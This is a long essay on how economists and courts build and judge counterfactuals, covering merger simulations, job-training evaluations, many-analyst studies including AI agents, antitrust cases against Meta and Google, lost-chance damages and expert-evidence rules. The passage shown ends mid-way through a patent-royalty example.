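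Competition authorities have to judge mergers before they happen, so economists often simulate the outcome with a structural model. This is a set of equations for how buyers choose and how firms set prices, which the economist fits to prices and sales in the existing market. Suppose two crisp makers want to merge. If one of them raised its price by 10 cents, it would lose 1,000 sales, 300 of them to the other maker, which earns 50 cents on each. Before the merger, that €150 goes to a rival. Afterwards the merged firm keeps it, so a price rise that was previously unprofitable may become profitable.

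The economist estimates how buyers would switch between every pair of products, changes who owns which products in the model, and predicts each product's price by solving for the prices at which no firm would gain by changing its own. The economist assumes that buyers' preferences and the way firms compete stay the same. Economists usually model this as Bertrand competition, in which each firm sets its prices taking its rivals' prices as given.

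### Changed behaviour and distant counterfactuals

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust their behaviour to the new policy. Economists call this the Lucas critique. For example, data from the 1950s and 1960s showed that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, partly because people did not expect the inflation. If a government had used this pattern to justify raising inflation to reduce unemployment, the gain in employment would have disappeared once workers and firms expected the higher inflation and built it into wages and prices.

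Lucas wanted economists to model what policy does not alter, such as preferences and technology, and to work out people's behaviour from that. His critique therefore supports structural models, but only those that get these features right. The critique applies equally to simple comparisons. If a ministry measures the effect of surprise factory inspections, it cannot expect the same effect after it starts publishing the dates.

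The political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng warned in 2006 that the further a counterfactual lies from the observed cases, the more the answer depends on the choice of model instead of the data, even when nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose that every plant in a data set had between 2 and 8 inspections a year. One economist fits a straight line that starts at 50 incidents and falls by 2 with each inspection. Another fits a curve that starts at 51 incidents and falls by 5% with each inspection. Between 2 and 8 inspections, the two differ by less than one incident, so the data give little reason to prefer either. At 25 inspections, the line predicts no incidents and the curve predicts 14.

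Each economist could also report a narrow margin of error, because the usual calculation assumes the model is correct. King and Zeng recommended first checking whether the counterfactual lies within the range of the observed cases on all variables together. For example, the data may include many large plants and many plants with eight inspections, but no large plant with eight inspections.

### Job training, checked against an experiment

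In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde tested the standard methods on a problem whose answer he already knew from an experiment. Imbens and Xu (2024) review his study and rerun it with modern methods in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*. In the 1970s, the National Supported Work programme gave up to a year of training to Americans with very poor job prospects, and the training was assigned at random among applicants in the study. It raised annual earnings by about $851 for women and $886 for men. LaLonde then replaced the experiment's untreated group with people from two national surveys, as an economist without an experiment would have to do.

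Many of the estimates were large and negative, as if the training had done harm. They varied widely between methods, and how well a model fitted the data was little help in deciding which to believe. LaLonde also tried models with an extra equation for who joins the programme. Their estimates were somewhat closer to the experimental result but still varied widely. The people in the surveys were very different from the trainees. Men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 in 1975, before training, while men in the two surveys had earned about $14,000 and $19,000.

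In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reported that they could recover the experimental result by comparing trainees only with similar people in the surveys. In the subset of men they used, the experimental effect was $1,794. Imbens and Xu applied a range of methods, some based on machine learning, to the same subset. With the first survey, several of their estimates came close to $1,794. After they dropped people without a counterpart in the other group, the experimental figure for those who remained was $1,911, and all the estimates were near it. After the same trimming with the second survey, the experimental figure was $306, but the estimates were all negative. The margins of error were too wide to rule out chance.

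Imbens and Xu then ran a placebo test, estimating the effect of the training on earnings in 1975, before it took place. The true effect must be zero, and the experimental data gave a figure close to that. Every method gave a large negative figure with either survey, including the one that had just yielded the right answer. The main estimates could still be right, because the test has to leave 1975 earnings out of the adjustment, and adjusting for them may be what makes the groups comparable. But the result removes an important reason to trust those estimates. Without the experiment, a researcher might have taken the agreement among many methods as confirmation, when it showed only that they were measuring the same difference between two groups of people, which need not be the effect of training.

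Some non-experimental data do pass placebo tests. Imbens and Xu also studied lottery players in Massachusetts whose earnings were on record for six years before they won, and the tests supported the comparison.

Estimates of how the effect varied from person to person were much less accurate than estimates of the average. In the experimental data, the estimated effects for different kinds of trainee ran from −$236 to $3,817. With the first survey and no trimming, they ran from −$5,667 to $7,102, even though the average was about right. *Assessing Treatment Effect Variation in Observational Studies* (2019) similarly reports that most analysts working on the same artificial data set agreed closely on the average effect but disagreed considerably about how it varied. An average accurate enough to evaluate a programme may therefore be a poor guide to what one claimant lost.

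### Merger forecasts, checked against later prices

Economists can check a merger simulation against what later happens to prices, but only for mergers that went ahead. Even then, the "actual" effect is itself an estimate, usually from difference-in-differences.

Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations*, compared predictions with outcomes for 101 mergers of makers of packaged consumer goods. The simulations typically predicted larger price changes than those that followed, but they identified the mergers with large price changes better than simpler approximations or rules of thumb based on market structure did. This is useful to an authority deciding which mergers to challenge, because it mainly needs to rank them, but a court calculating an overcharge also needs the size to be right. Selection may explain part of the overprediction,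 if authorities allow mergers when they have good reasons, such as expected cost savings, to expect smaller price increases than the simulation predicts.

The assumption about how firms compete can account for much of the error in a merger simulation. *Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI* (2025) estimates, using difference-in-differences, that one merger raised prices by 2.92%. The standard simulation, which assumes Bertrand competition, predicted an average rise of 6.66%, and a more flexible model of firms' pricing predicted 2.16%. The standard simulation's median prediction was only 1.45%, so a few extreme predictions, of up to 40%, pulled up its average.

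Economists can also know how a merger affected prices without knowing why. Aryal (2025), in *Bridging Retrospective and Prospective Merger Analyses*, compared the two kinds of evidence for American airline mergers. The results could mean either that the mergers saved little money, or that they saved a good deal but also made it easier for airlines to coordinate, which cancelled the benefit. A regulator would want to know which explanation is right, because they have different implications for the next merger.

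### One data set, 146 answers

Competent economists with the same data and the same question can also get different results. To measure how different, Huntington-Klein and Portner (2025), in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, asked 146 teams to estimate how much DACA raised the share of eligible people who worked full-time. DACA, a 2012 American programme, protected from deportation some immigrants who had arrived as children and let them work legally. The teams all used the same large government survey and did the task three times, with less freedom each time.

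| | Median estimate | Middle half of estimates | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice of method | 2.6 | 1.2 to 4.3 | −4.9 and 66 |
| Prescribed comparison groups | 3.4 | 1.8 to 5.8 | −9 and 85 |
| Prescribed groups and cleaned data | 5.1 | 3.6 to 6.0 | −81 and 65 |

The figures are in percentage points, and the calculation gives more weight to more precise estimates. When teams chose freely, the middle half of the estimates spanned 3.1 points, which was more than the median effect. Prescribing the comparison groups made the spread slightly wider, largely because some teams did not follow the instructions exactly. The spread was narrowest when the organisers supplied cleaned data, although the fall in variance was not statistically significant. The median effect nearly doubled between the first round and the last.

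Much of the variation came from decisions that readers of a published paper rarely see, such as whom to include in the sample. In the first round, the middle half of sample sizes ranged from about 62,000 to 357,000 people. Most submissions used a unique set of control variables, but here this made little difference to the results. Neither peer review nor the researchers' experience had a detectable effect on the estimates. Each team's reported margin of error included none of this variation.

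Some of the spread may come from teams estimating different effects rather than disagreeing about the same one. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) points out that analyses of the same data can estimate effects on different groups of people, even when they use the same units and the same name for the treatment. For example, a team that compares DACA recipients with slightly older immigrants and a team that compares them with all immigrants may both be right about different quantities. Analysts have to check that such results estimate the same effect before averaging them.

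AI agents can now repeat this kind of study cheaply. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents running Claude models the same stock-market data and six hypotheses to test. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, whereas the human study it repeated took the equivalent of 27 years of work. Like people, the agents disagreed because they made different defensible choices, but their choices varied less. Whether an agent measured trading volume in dollars or shares explained 95% of the variation in the volume results. Written reviews by other agents hardly changed the spread of results. The spread shrank sharply when the agents saw the five top-rated reports, but largely because they imitated them. Agreement among AI analysts can therefore come from shared habits or copying rather than strong evidence.

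The choice of model and the wording of the task also affect the estimates. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) varied both and obtained estimates from negative to positive for the same hypothesis. Gao and Xiao had agents list the defensible ways to analyse ten published studies and then run them all, producing 1,755 estimates. The published effects mostly kept their direction but often lost their statistical significance.

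### An experiment in court: FTC v. Meta

In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg weighed several of these methods against each other. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, claimed that Meta had a monopoly in apps for keeping up with friends and family. It said this market included Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe, but not TikTok or YouTube. The legal test was a counterfactual: if a single firm controlled Facebook and Instagram and made them about 5% worse than they would be under competition, would so many users go elsewhere that its profits would fall?

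Meta had records of how nearly 50,000 people used their phones over 18 weeks. When they spent less time on Facebook or Instagram, they tended to spend more on YouTube and TikTok. Boasberg found this compelling but recognised that other changes might have affected the result. A big sporting event could draw people to YouTube and away from Instagram in the same week, even if they did not see the two as substitutes.

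John List, an economist testifying for Meta, had run an experiment that ruled out such explanations. He recruited 6,000 people and tracked their phones for four weeks. He then chose some of them at random and paid them $4 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram, while the others received a fixed weekly payment. The paid group cut its use by about two-thirds. A sporting event would have affected both groups equally, so any difference in their use of other apps came from the payment or from chance. Boasberg therefore ranked the experiment above the usage records and called it the "single best evidence" of what users considered alternatives.

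List also adjusted for popularity, because popular apps gain from any free time. He divided each app's share of the time that people moved by its share of their time before the experiment. A ratio above 1 means that the app is a closer substitute than its popularity alone would suggest. Among people who cut back on Instagram, the ratio was 2.7 for TikTok, 2.5 for YouTube, 2.4 for Facebook and 2.1 for Snapchat.

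Two natural experiments, in which outside events made apps unavailable to some or all users, supported the same conclusion. India banned TikTok in 2020, and List built a synthetic control for India from several other countries. Nine months after the ban, Indians spent over 60% more time on Facebook, while the synthetic control showed no change. Their time on Instagram rose by 150%, compared with about 25% in the synthetic control, so it was roughly twice what it would have been without the ban. In October 2021, a fault took Meta's own apps offline for several hours. TikTok gained the largest share of the extra use of other apps, followed by YouTube, and Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok.

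Boasberg acknowledged that none of this evidence matched the legal test, which is how users would respond if an app became slightly worse. The ban and the outage removed an app completely, the outage and the payments were temporary, and India is a different market. The court therefore had to infer the effect of a small change from the effects of large ones, which takes some judgment. Boasberg ruled for Meta because the different kinds of evidence agreed and the FTC had no measurements of substitution to counter it.

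The FTC's main objection was the Cellophane fallacy, named after an antitrust case about the wrapping material. A monopolist raises its price until customers begin to leave, so switching at the current price may indicate monopoly rather than competition. Boasberg answered that the fallacy would not change which apps were the closest substitutes, and could not explain why people moved to Meta's apps when TikTok disappeared. He also said that the fallacy was a risk only if Meta was a monopolist, which the FTC had not shown by other evidence. That last answer is the weakest, because the court was using the switching evidence to help decide whether Meta was a monopolist.

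The FTC also argued that movement from TikTok to Facebook does not show that Facebook users would move to TikTok. ITIF, a think tank critical of the FTC's case, replied in *Economic Experiments Weaken FTC's Case Against Meta* (2025) that substitution generally works in both directions. It also gave a better reply, that List had used payments to test whether Facebook users would move to TikTok.

### Predicting policies that nobody has tried

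Economists disagree about what to rely on when no past case matches the proposed change. In 2010 Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke argued that experiments and carefully chosen comparisons had made economics more believable. Taking mergers as an example, they preferred direct studies of how past mergers had affected prices over elaborate simulations. Readers can see and dispute what a simple comparison assumes, whereas in a large model it may be hard to tell which equation produced the answer. LaLonde's results support them, since more modelling did not make up for a poor comparison group.

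Aviv Nevo and Michael Whinston replied in the same year that a past merger is informative only about similar mergers, and that deciding which mergers are similar requires a theory. A model can use what is known about the two firms that want to merge. Later evidence supports this point. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman (2023), in *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement*, found that mergers in American consumer goods changed prices by between −0.6% and 1.0% on average, depending on the method. But the effects had a standard deviation of 4.0 to 7.5 percentage points, so the average is of little use for predicting the next merger's effect.

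Majure and Sfekas (2025), in *Is There a Better Approach to Vertical Merger Analysis?*, discuss mergers between a supplier and its customer, which can create business relationships that did not exist before. A model fitted to the old market can represent stronger or weaker versions of existing incentives, but it cannot show what an entirely new arrangement would do. When the US government tried to stop AT&T from buying Time Warner, its expert's model predicted that the merger would raise the prices of television channels. The judge rejected the model in 2018 as contrary to "all of the real-world testimony". Majure was the Justice Department's director of economics when it brought that case. He and Sfekas suggest starting from what people in the industry expect to happen, then looking for evidence that shows which of their predictions is more likely to be right. Those people know the business,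 but they often have money at stake in the decision.

Research design can test a model, so the two approaches are less opposed than the argument suggests. Economists know that simulations tend to overpredict only because they have studied past mergers. Ashenfelter, Hosken and Weinberg called for such studies in *Generating Evidence to Guide Merger Enforcement* because authorities had to forecast with very little evidence on how earlier mergers had turned out.

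In 2006, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin used an experiment to test a model's predictions. A Mexican programme paid poor families to keep their children in school, and the government had chosen at random which villages received the payments first. Todd and Wolpin fitted a model of families' decisions without using the results from the villages that received payments, then predicted what the payments would do there. The predictions were reasonably close, so the researchers used the model to compare payment schedules that Mexico had never tried. The test gives good reason to trust the model on somewhat larger payments, or on payments for different school years, but much less reason to trust it on a reform that also changes the schools.

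## How much uncertainty courts accept

A court has to reach a verdict even when competent teams would give it different estimates. American courts require plaintiffs to prove damages with reasonable certainty, which allows an approximate figure but not a speculative one. How approximate the figure can be depends partly on which part of the counterfactual is uncertain and partly on who caused the uncertainty.

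### Proving the harm and estimating its size

The rule comes from two Supreme Court cases. In the 1920s, three established makers of vegetable parchment, a greaseproof paper, conspired to drive out a new competitor, Story Parchment, by selling below cost. A jury awarded the company $65,000, which the trial court tripled under antitrust law. An appeals court threw out the award because it thought the damages were too speculative. In *Story Parchment v. Paterson* (1931), the Supreme Court restored it. The justices held that the ban on uncertain damages applies to losses that may not have come from the wrong. Once a plaintiff has shown that the wrong cost it money, a jury may settle the amount by reasonable inference, even if the result is approximate.

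*Bigelow v. RKO* (1946) concerned a Chicago cinema, the Jackson Park. Film distributors and cinema chains had arranged for their own cinemas to show new films before it could. The Jackson Park's owners offered two estimates of their loss. A comparable cinema belonging to one of the conspirators had earned about $116,000 more over five years, and their own receipts were about $126,000 lower than earlier years suggested. The jury awarded $120,000 before tripling. The appeals court objected that neither comparison showed what the Jackson Park would have earned in a free market. The objection had some merit, because the rival cinema was profiting from the conspiracy and might have earned less without it.

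The Supreme Court accepted the estimates anyway. It held that a wrongdoer must bear the risk of the uncertainty "which his own wrong has created". Otherwise the conspirators would have benefited from rigging the market so thoroughly that no free market was left for comparison. Juries still may not guess, and the plaintiff must produce the best data available.

This rule decides who loses when the evidence is insufficient, but it does not make the estimate more accurate. Someone who wanted to know what Chicago cinemas earn under open competition, and had no wrongdoer to hold responsible, would have no reason to accept the $120,000 estimate as readily as the Supreme Court did.

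### Probable outcomes and lost chances

Sometimes the doubt is about a single event that everything else depends on. In an example from Allen and colleagues, the plaintiff has lost the chance to bring a drug to market. The plaintiff would have gained $2 billion if the regulator had approved the drug and lost $1 billion if it had rejected it. An economist would weight each result by its probability, but a court may ask only which result was more likely and then treat it as certain.

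| Chance of approval | Expected loss to the plaintiff | What a court may award |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 × $2 billion − 0.1 × $1 billion = $1.7 billion | $2 billion |
| 40% | 0.4 × $2 billion − 0.6 × $1 billion = $200 million | Nothing |

One defense of the all-or-nothing award is that it can be closer to the true loss on average. At a 90% chance of success, an award of $2 billion is exactly right nine times in ten and $3 billion too high otherwise, for an average error of $300 million. An award of the expected loss, $1.7 billion, is off by $300 million nine times in ten and by $2.7 billion otherwise, for an average error of $540 million. But over many such cases, the all-or-nothing rule makes defendants pay more than the harm they did when success was likely, and lets them pay nothing when it was not. A company that destroyed only projects with a 40% chance of success would never pay anything.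 The expected loss is therefore the better measure if the aim is to make careless or dishonest companies bear the cost of what they do, while the court's rule is better if the aim is to come close to the true loss in the case at hand.

English judges use both methods. *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911) concerned a contest in which newspaper readers chose among some 6,000 women who wanted to become actresses. Miss Chaplin was one of 50 finalists, from whom Seymour Hicks, an actor and theatre manager, was to pick 12. He gave her no reasonable opportunity to attend the interview. The prizes were three-year engagements at £3 to £5 a week, worth £624 on average. If every finalist had an equal chance, Miss Chaplin lost about £150, before subtracting anything she could earn elsewhere. The jury awarded her £100. Hicks argued that the loss was impossible to assess and that she would probably not have won, but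 the Court of Appeal upheld the award because the chance itself had value.

*Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995) set out when a claimant can recover damages for a lost chance. Allied Maples had bought businesses from another group, and its solicitors had failed to warn it that the contract no longer protected it against liabilities under old leases. With proper advice, it might have asked for the protection back, and the seller might have agreed. The Court of Appeal held that a claimant must prove on the balance of probabilities what it would have done itself. It need only show a real or substantial chance that someone else, such as the seller, would have acted as it claims, and the damages are then reduced to reflect that chance.

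Suppose that £1 million is at stake, and that there is a 60% chance the claimant would have asked and a 40% chance the seller would then have agreed. The chance of both is 24%, which makes the expected loss £240,000, but the court treats the 60% as certain and awards £400,000. If the first probability were 45%, it would award nothing. The award is therefore not an estimate of the expected loss, although it looks like one.

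English judges also do not extend the rule to most medical cases. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless, and the delay reduced his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords refused damages for the lost chance by three votes to two, because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment. Miss Chaplin had received damages for losing a smaller chance, 24%. The judges relied partly on the idea that causes nobody can see have already fixed the course of a disease, whereas a person's choice is open. That is a weak reason to treat the cases differently, because the court faces the same uncertainty in both.

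### The probability that an act was necessary

Courts that insist on "more likely than not" need a way to get from statistics about a group to a probability for one claimant. Suppose that 3% of workers exposed to a chemical develop a disease, compared with 1% of workers who were not exposed. One of the exposed workers falls ill and sues. Of 1,000 exposed workers, 30 fall ill, and 10 would have fallen ill anyway. The chemical therefore made the difference for 20 of the 30. Pearl calls this share the probability of necessity:

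probability of necessity = (risk with − risk without) / risk with = (3% − 1%) / 3% = 2/3

Two thirds is more than a half, so the claimant passes, as she would whenever exposure more than doubles the risk. With a rate of 1% without exposure, all 30 can win, including the 10 who would have fallen ill anyway. If that rate were 1.6%, the formula would give 47%, and none of the 30 would receive anything, although the chemical had made 14 of them ill.

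The formula assumes that the exposed workers would have had the same 1% risk as the others without the exposure. If they were older, and 2% of them would have fallen ill anyway, the probability drops to one third and the claim fails.

It also assumes that the chemical never protects anyone. Without this assumption, the illness rates would fit more than one account of what the chemical did, just as the accident rates of regulated and unregulated plants fitted two accounts of what regulation did. If the chemical did keep some workers healthy who would otherwise have fallen ill, then fewer than 10 of the 30 would have been ill anyway, and the probability would be higher than two thirds, which would favour the claimant.

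Even without the chemical, some of the 10 might have developed the disease during the study, but years later. The formula counts them as unharmed, although the chemical took healthy years from them. The result is also an average over the exposed workers, so a claimant with a family history of the disease may have a quite different probability from a colleague without one.

### Microsoft and the history nobody could reconstruct

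Rates like these come from counting many similar people. In a dispute over how one company kept control of one market, there are no similar cases to count, so American judges have relaxed the standard for proving causation.

In the 1990s nearly all personal computers with Intel-compatible processors ran Microsoft's Windows. Netscape's web browser was a threat because programmers might one day have written software for the browser instead of the operating system, making Windows less necessary. Microsoft kept Netscape from spreading, partly through restrictive contracts with computer makers and internet providers. Nobody could show that Netscape would otherwise have become a real alternative to Windows, and the trial judge did not find that it would have.

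In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held Microsoft liable even though, it wrote, neither the government nor a court could "confidently reconstruct a product's hypothetical technological development" in a world without Microsoft's conduct. It was enough that the conduct reasonably appeared capable of contributing significantly to keeping the monopoly. The court reasoned that a stricter test would encourage monopolists to act against young rivals earlier, before those rivals had done anything from which a court could infer their future.

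The reasoning resembles *Bigelow*, since the wrongdoer again bears the uncertainty, but it goes much further. The cinema owners in *Bigelow* had to prove that the conspiracy had caused them some loss, and only the amount could be estimated. In *Microsoft*, the D.C. Circuit inferred the causal link itself. However, it required a clearer indication that a company's conduct caused its dominance before a judge could break the company up, and it set aside an order that would have split Microsoft in two. In 2002, the judge who took over the case turned this into a sliding scale, under which a more severe remedy requires stronger evidence of causation.

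### The Google search remedies

Judge Amit Mehta applied that scale to Google. In 2024 he had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in general search by paying Apple, phone makers, mobile carriers and browser developers to make it the exclusive default. Google paid more than $26 billion for these defaults in 2021, and about half of all American searches went through them. In his opinion on remedies, *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025), he declined to reconstruct the obvious counterfactual of how Google and its rivals would have developed without the exclusive deals, a problem he considered "intractable".

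Google argued that little would have been different in the but-for world, without the deals. It already had 80% of searches in 2009, before the period in dispute, and it had the best search engine. It pointed out that no one had shown that any distributor wanted another default, or proved that Apple would have built its own search engine. Mehta agreed that Google owed much of its success to good engineering and to Microsoft's slowness in adapting to mobile phones. But he found that the deals had deprived rivals of search data they needed to improve, and had discouraged others from entering the market. Google's share had risen to 89.2% by 2020. He concluded that the evidence supported a strong inference that the deals had contributed significantly to Google's monopoly, but he did not say how much of it was due to them.

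He then matched the remedies to that degree of confidence. He banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, and to supply them with search results and advertisements while they built their own systems. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser because the evidence did not show that enough of Google's dominance came from illegal conduct. Google wanted him to calculate how much of its data and revenue came from the illegal deals before he treated them as gains from the violation, but he found no legal authority that required such precision.

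The judge was more willing to reason about counterfactuals when he was predicting the effects of a remedy. The government had asked him to ban Google's payments for default placement. He predicted that distributors would at first keep Google as the default without payment, because it was the best search engine, and that Google would save tens of billions of dollars. Phone makers and browser developers would lose income, and might raise prices or innovate less. He admitted that he could not predict any of these harms with certainty, but thought the risk large enough to refuse the ban. He would not have accepted the same counterfactual as proof of what rivals had lost. The certainty he required therefore depended on what he was using the counterfactual for. This is defensible, because a judge who is unsure about a drastic order has reason to hold back.

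### What the economists told the appeals court

In May 2026 a group of economists and legal scholars told the D.C. Circuit that refusing to analyse a but-for world was a mistake. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Brief of Economists and Legal Scholars to D.C. Circuit* formally supports neither party, although its argument helps Google. Its signatories say that a court does not need to know Google's exact but-for market share, but does need some idea of what competition was lost. Otherwise, they argue, its remedy may produce a market that would never have existed even if Google had obeyed the law. They note that the government's own expert analysed a but-for world in its case against an alliance between American Airlines and JetBlue, and that experiments carried great weight in *FTC v. Meta*.

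They also point to evidence already in the record. When Firefox made Yahoo its default, up to 80% of users switched back to Google. Most people choose Google when a screen offers them several search engines. An Apple executive testified that no price Microsoft could offer would have persuaded Apple to make Bing its default.

All of this evidence describes what people would do if the default changed but each search engine stayed as good as it is. The disputed counterfactual is what the rivals would have become after a decade with more users and data. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), the government replies that distributors' preference for Google while it was holding its rivals back cannot show that holding them back had no effect. On Windows computers, where Bing is the default in Microsoft's browser, the extra searches helped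 Bing improve until it was nearly as good as Google. The government also asks why Google paid $26 billion a year for defaults that its rivals supposedly had no chance of winning. The payments are good evidence that Google expected the defaults to matter, but they give little indication of how much market share the defaults secured. Even the Firefox figure partly supports the government, since a fifth or more of the users stayed with a search engine they had not chosen.

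The government has precedent for calling strict but-for proof an impossible burden. In a 1949 exclusive-dealing case, the Supreme Court described such a standard as at least ill-suited to courts, if not "virtually impossible to meet". The U.S. Department of Justice adds that Google's own expert admitted that nobody was going to present a but-for world in this case, or in most cases. It also argues, on the same principle as *Bigelow*, that Google should not benefit from gaps in the record, because it failed to preserve employees' chat messages even after it had been told to keep documents.

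Some former antitrust officials want the appeals court to go further than Google has asked and require but-for proof of an anticompetitive effect before it infers that conduct maintained a monopoly. They rely on *Rambus v. FTC* (2008). Rambus, a chip technology company, had not disclosed its patents to a body that set standards for computer memory. The Federal Trade Commission found that, with full disclosure, the body would either have chosen another technology or have demanded a promise of reasonable licence fees. The D.C. Circuit found too little evidence for the first possibility. It held that, under the second, Rambus's silence would only have led to higher prices, which was not enough to show harm to competition. The Commission lost because it could not show which of the two would have happened. The government reads the decision more narrowly, as a ruling about what counts as harm to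 competition, and points out that it left the *Microsoft* standard in place.

The two sides are closer than their language suggests. At the liability trial, Google did not dispute that it would have had fewer searches without the defaults. That is a counterfactual, though a far easier one to support than a claim that Bing would have had 25% of the market by 2020. The economists are right that a court can learn something useful about the but-for world, such as that Google would probably have kept a large lead for some time. They are less convincing when they imply that the methods used in *FTC v. Meta* could settle how a technology would have developed over ten years, because an experiment lasting a few weeks measures only how users respond to the products they have. Abrams has tried to find a middle course with a but-for test for Google's bidding based on market design, the branch of economics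 that studies how rules, such as those of an auction, shape results.

Google filed its appeal on 16 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). The government and the states have cross-appealed because they still want the ban on payments, but they have given up on the sale of Chrome. Another group of economists and scholars supports them in the *Brief of Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026), arguing that a monopolist can always outbid a newcomer for the default, because a monopoly is worth more to it than a share of a competitive market is to the newcomer. The group suggests letting Google pay for the default on only a fraction of devices. If rivals won the rest, that would also provide some of the missing evidence about what rivals can do with more users.

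Both parties asked the D.C. Circuit to prioritize the case and hear argument as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. When the government filed its final brief on 21 October, the court had not set an argument date.

### Realistic alternatives in European law

European judges have put more weight on whether the alternative world is realistic. *MasterCard v Commission* (2014), decided by the EU's Court of Justice, concerned the fee that a shop's bank pays to the customer's bank on each card payment. The European Commission had found that MasterCard's standard fees restricted competition. It compared them with a world that had no standard fee, where a rule stopped customers' banks from setting their own fee after a purchase. MasterCard objected that market forces would not have produced such a rule.

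The Court of Justice agreed that an economically workable alternative also had to be likely to come about, given how the market really operated. It then asked what MasterCard would have done. Without either a standard fee or the rule, the card system might have collapsed, and nothing suggested that MasterCard would have preferred collapse to adopting the rule. The court therefore upheld the Commission's comparison. The test resembles the one in *Grain Processing*, where the American court asked what the infringer would have done if it had respected the patent.

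The EU Court of Justice does not require a counterfactual in every case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping-comparison service in its search results. Google argued that the Commission should have worked out what would have happened without that conduct. The court rejected this argument in 2024. It held that the Commission must prove that the conduct caused the alleged effects, but can use a range of evidence to do so.

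## Rules for admitting expert and machine-generated evidence

In American jury trials, the judge decides whether the method behind an economist's but-for world is sound enough for the jury to hear. Federal judges apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. This test comes before the requirement of reasonable certainty, and a plaintiff whose only damages expert fails it may have no other way to prove an amount. Courts now also have to consider testimony from experts who consulted a chatbot, and machine output offered without an expert to support it.

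### The four conditions of Rule 702

Suppose the economist who compared cement prices in North and South and estimated an overcharge of €14 a tonne testified in an American federal court. The economist would need relevant knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, and the testimony would have to meet four conditions.

1. The testimony must help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact. An estimate of the cartel's effect on all building materials would not help if the plaintiffs bought only cement. The model in *Comcast*, which measured four effects when only one was still in dispute, had a similar defect.
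2. It must rest on sufficient facts or data. One month of prices on either side of the agreement would probably be too little.
3. It must come from reliable principles and methods. Difference-in-differences should pass easily.
4. The opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. The economist could fail here if she had picked South and ignored five other regions that resembled North more closely.

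Under the text in force since December 2023, the party offering the expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets all four conditions. According to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), the text changed because many courts and litigants had been treating the conditions as questions of weight, which the jury decides, when they are questions of admissibility, which the judge decides. A judge who doubted that South was a fair comparison might have let the economist testify and left the other side to challenge her in cross-examination. Now the judge must resolve that doubt before she testifies. The standard applies to the method, not the answer, so two economists with figures of €14 and €10 can both meet it, and the jury then chooses between them.

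### Daubert, Joiner and the expert's word

The last three conditions grew out of Supreme Court decisions of the 1990s. Until then many federal courts had followed *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 case about an early lie detector, and asked only whether experts in the field generally accepted a technique. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) replaced that test. The families of two children with birth defects blamed Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness that the mothers had taken. The Supreme Court told judges to look at the reasoning behind an expert's opinion, and suggested four factors:

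- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether other scientists have reviewed it for publication
- how often it gives wrong answers
- whether the field accepts it

Judges may also use other factors. In 1999 the Supreme Court extended the approach to experts who are not scientists. The families in *Daubert* lost when their case went back to the appeals court, partly because their experts could not show that Bendectin more than doubled the risk, the threshold at which the probability of necessity passes one half.

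Of the four factors, the error rate is the hardest to establish for a counterfactual. Researchers can measure the error rate of fingerprint examiners by giving them prints whose source is known and counting the mistakes, but they can't do this with but-for prices. The nearest substitute is to test the method where the answer is known from another source, as LaLonde did with the job-training experiment. His results were discouraging for methods that would have easily satisfied the other three factors. Peer review is of limited help because it covers the published technique, not the expert's choice of comparison region. Rule 702 excludes bad methods but provides no way to choose among defensible ones, so most of the 146 teams that estimated the effect of DACA could probably have testified under it.

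*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) concerned whether experts' data supported their conclusion. Robert Joiner, an electrician who had smoked, developed lung cancer in his thirties after working for years with fluid that contained PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. He made the counterfactual claim that without the PCBs, the cancer would not have appeared for many years, if at all. His experts relied partly on studies in which researchers had injected infant mice with massive doses, and partly on studies of workers that did not establish a link between PCBs and lung cancer. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts' testimony, explaining that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data "only by the *ipse dixit* of the expert", meaning only by the expert's say-so.

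Joiner's experts had data and the training to interpret it, but they could not explain how a tumour in an injected mouse was relevant to what would have happened to a man who got the fluid on his skin. A machine counterfactual faces the same objection when it cites real facts and then states an outcome that does not follow from them.

### Two rejected but-for worlds

Patent damages often depend on what royalty the two sides would have agreed on if the infringer had asked for a licence just before it began to infringe. EcoFactor, a company with patents on smart thermostats, won about $20 million from Google after its expert estimated this royalty as a rate per device. He took the rate from three licences that EcoFactor had granted to other companies, and told the jury that those companies had agreed to pay it.

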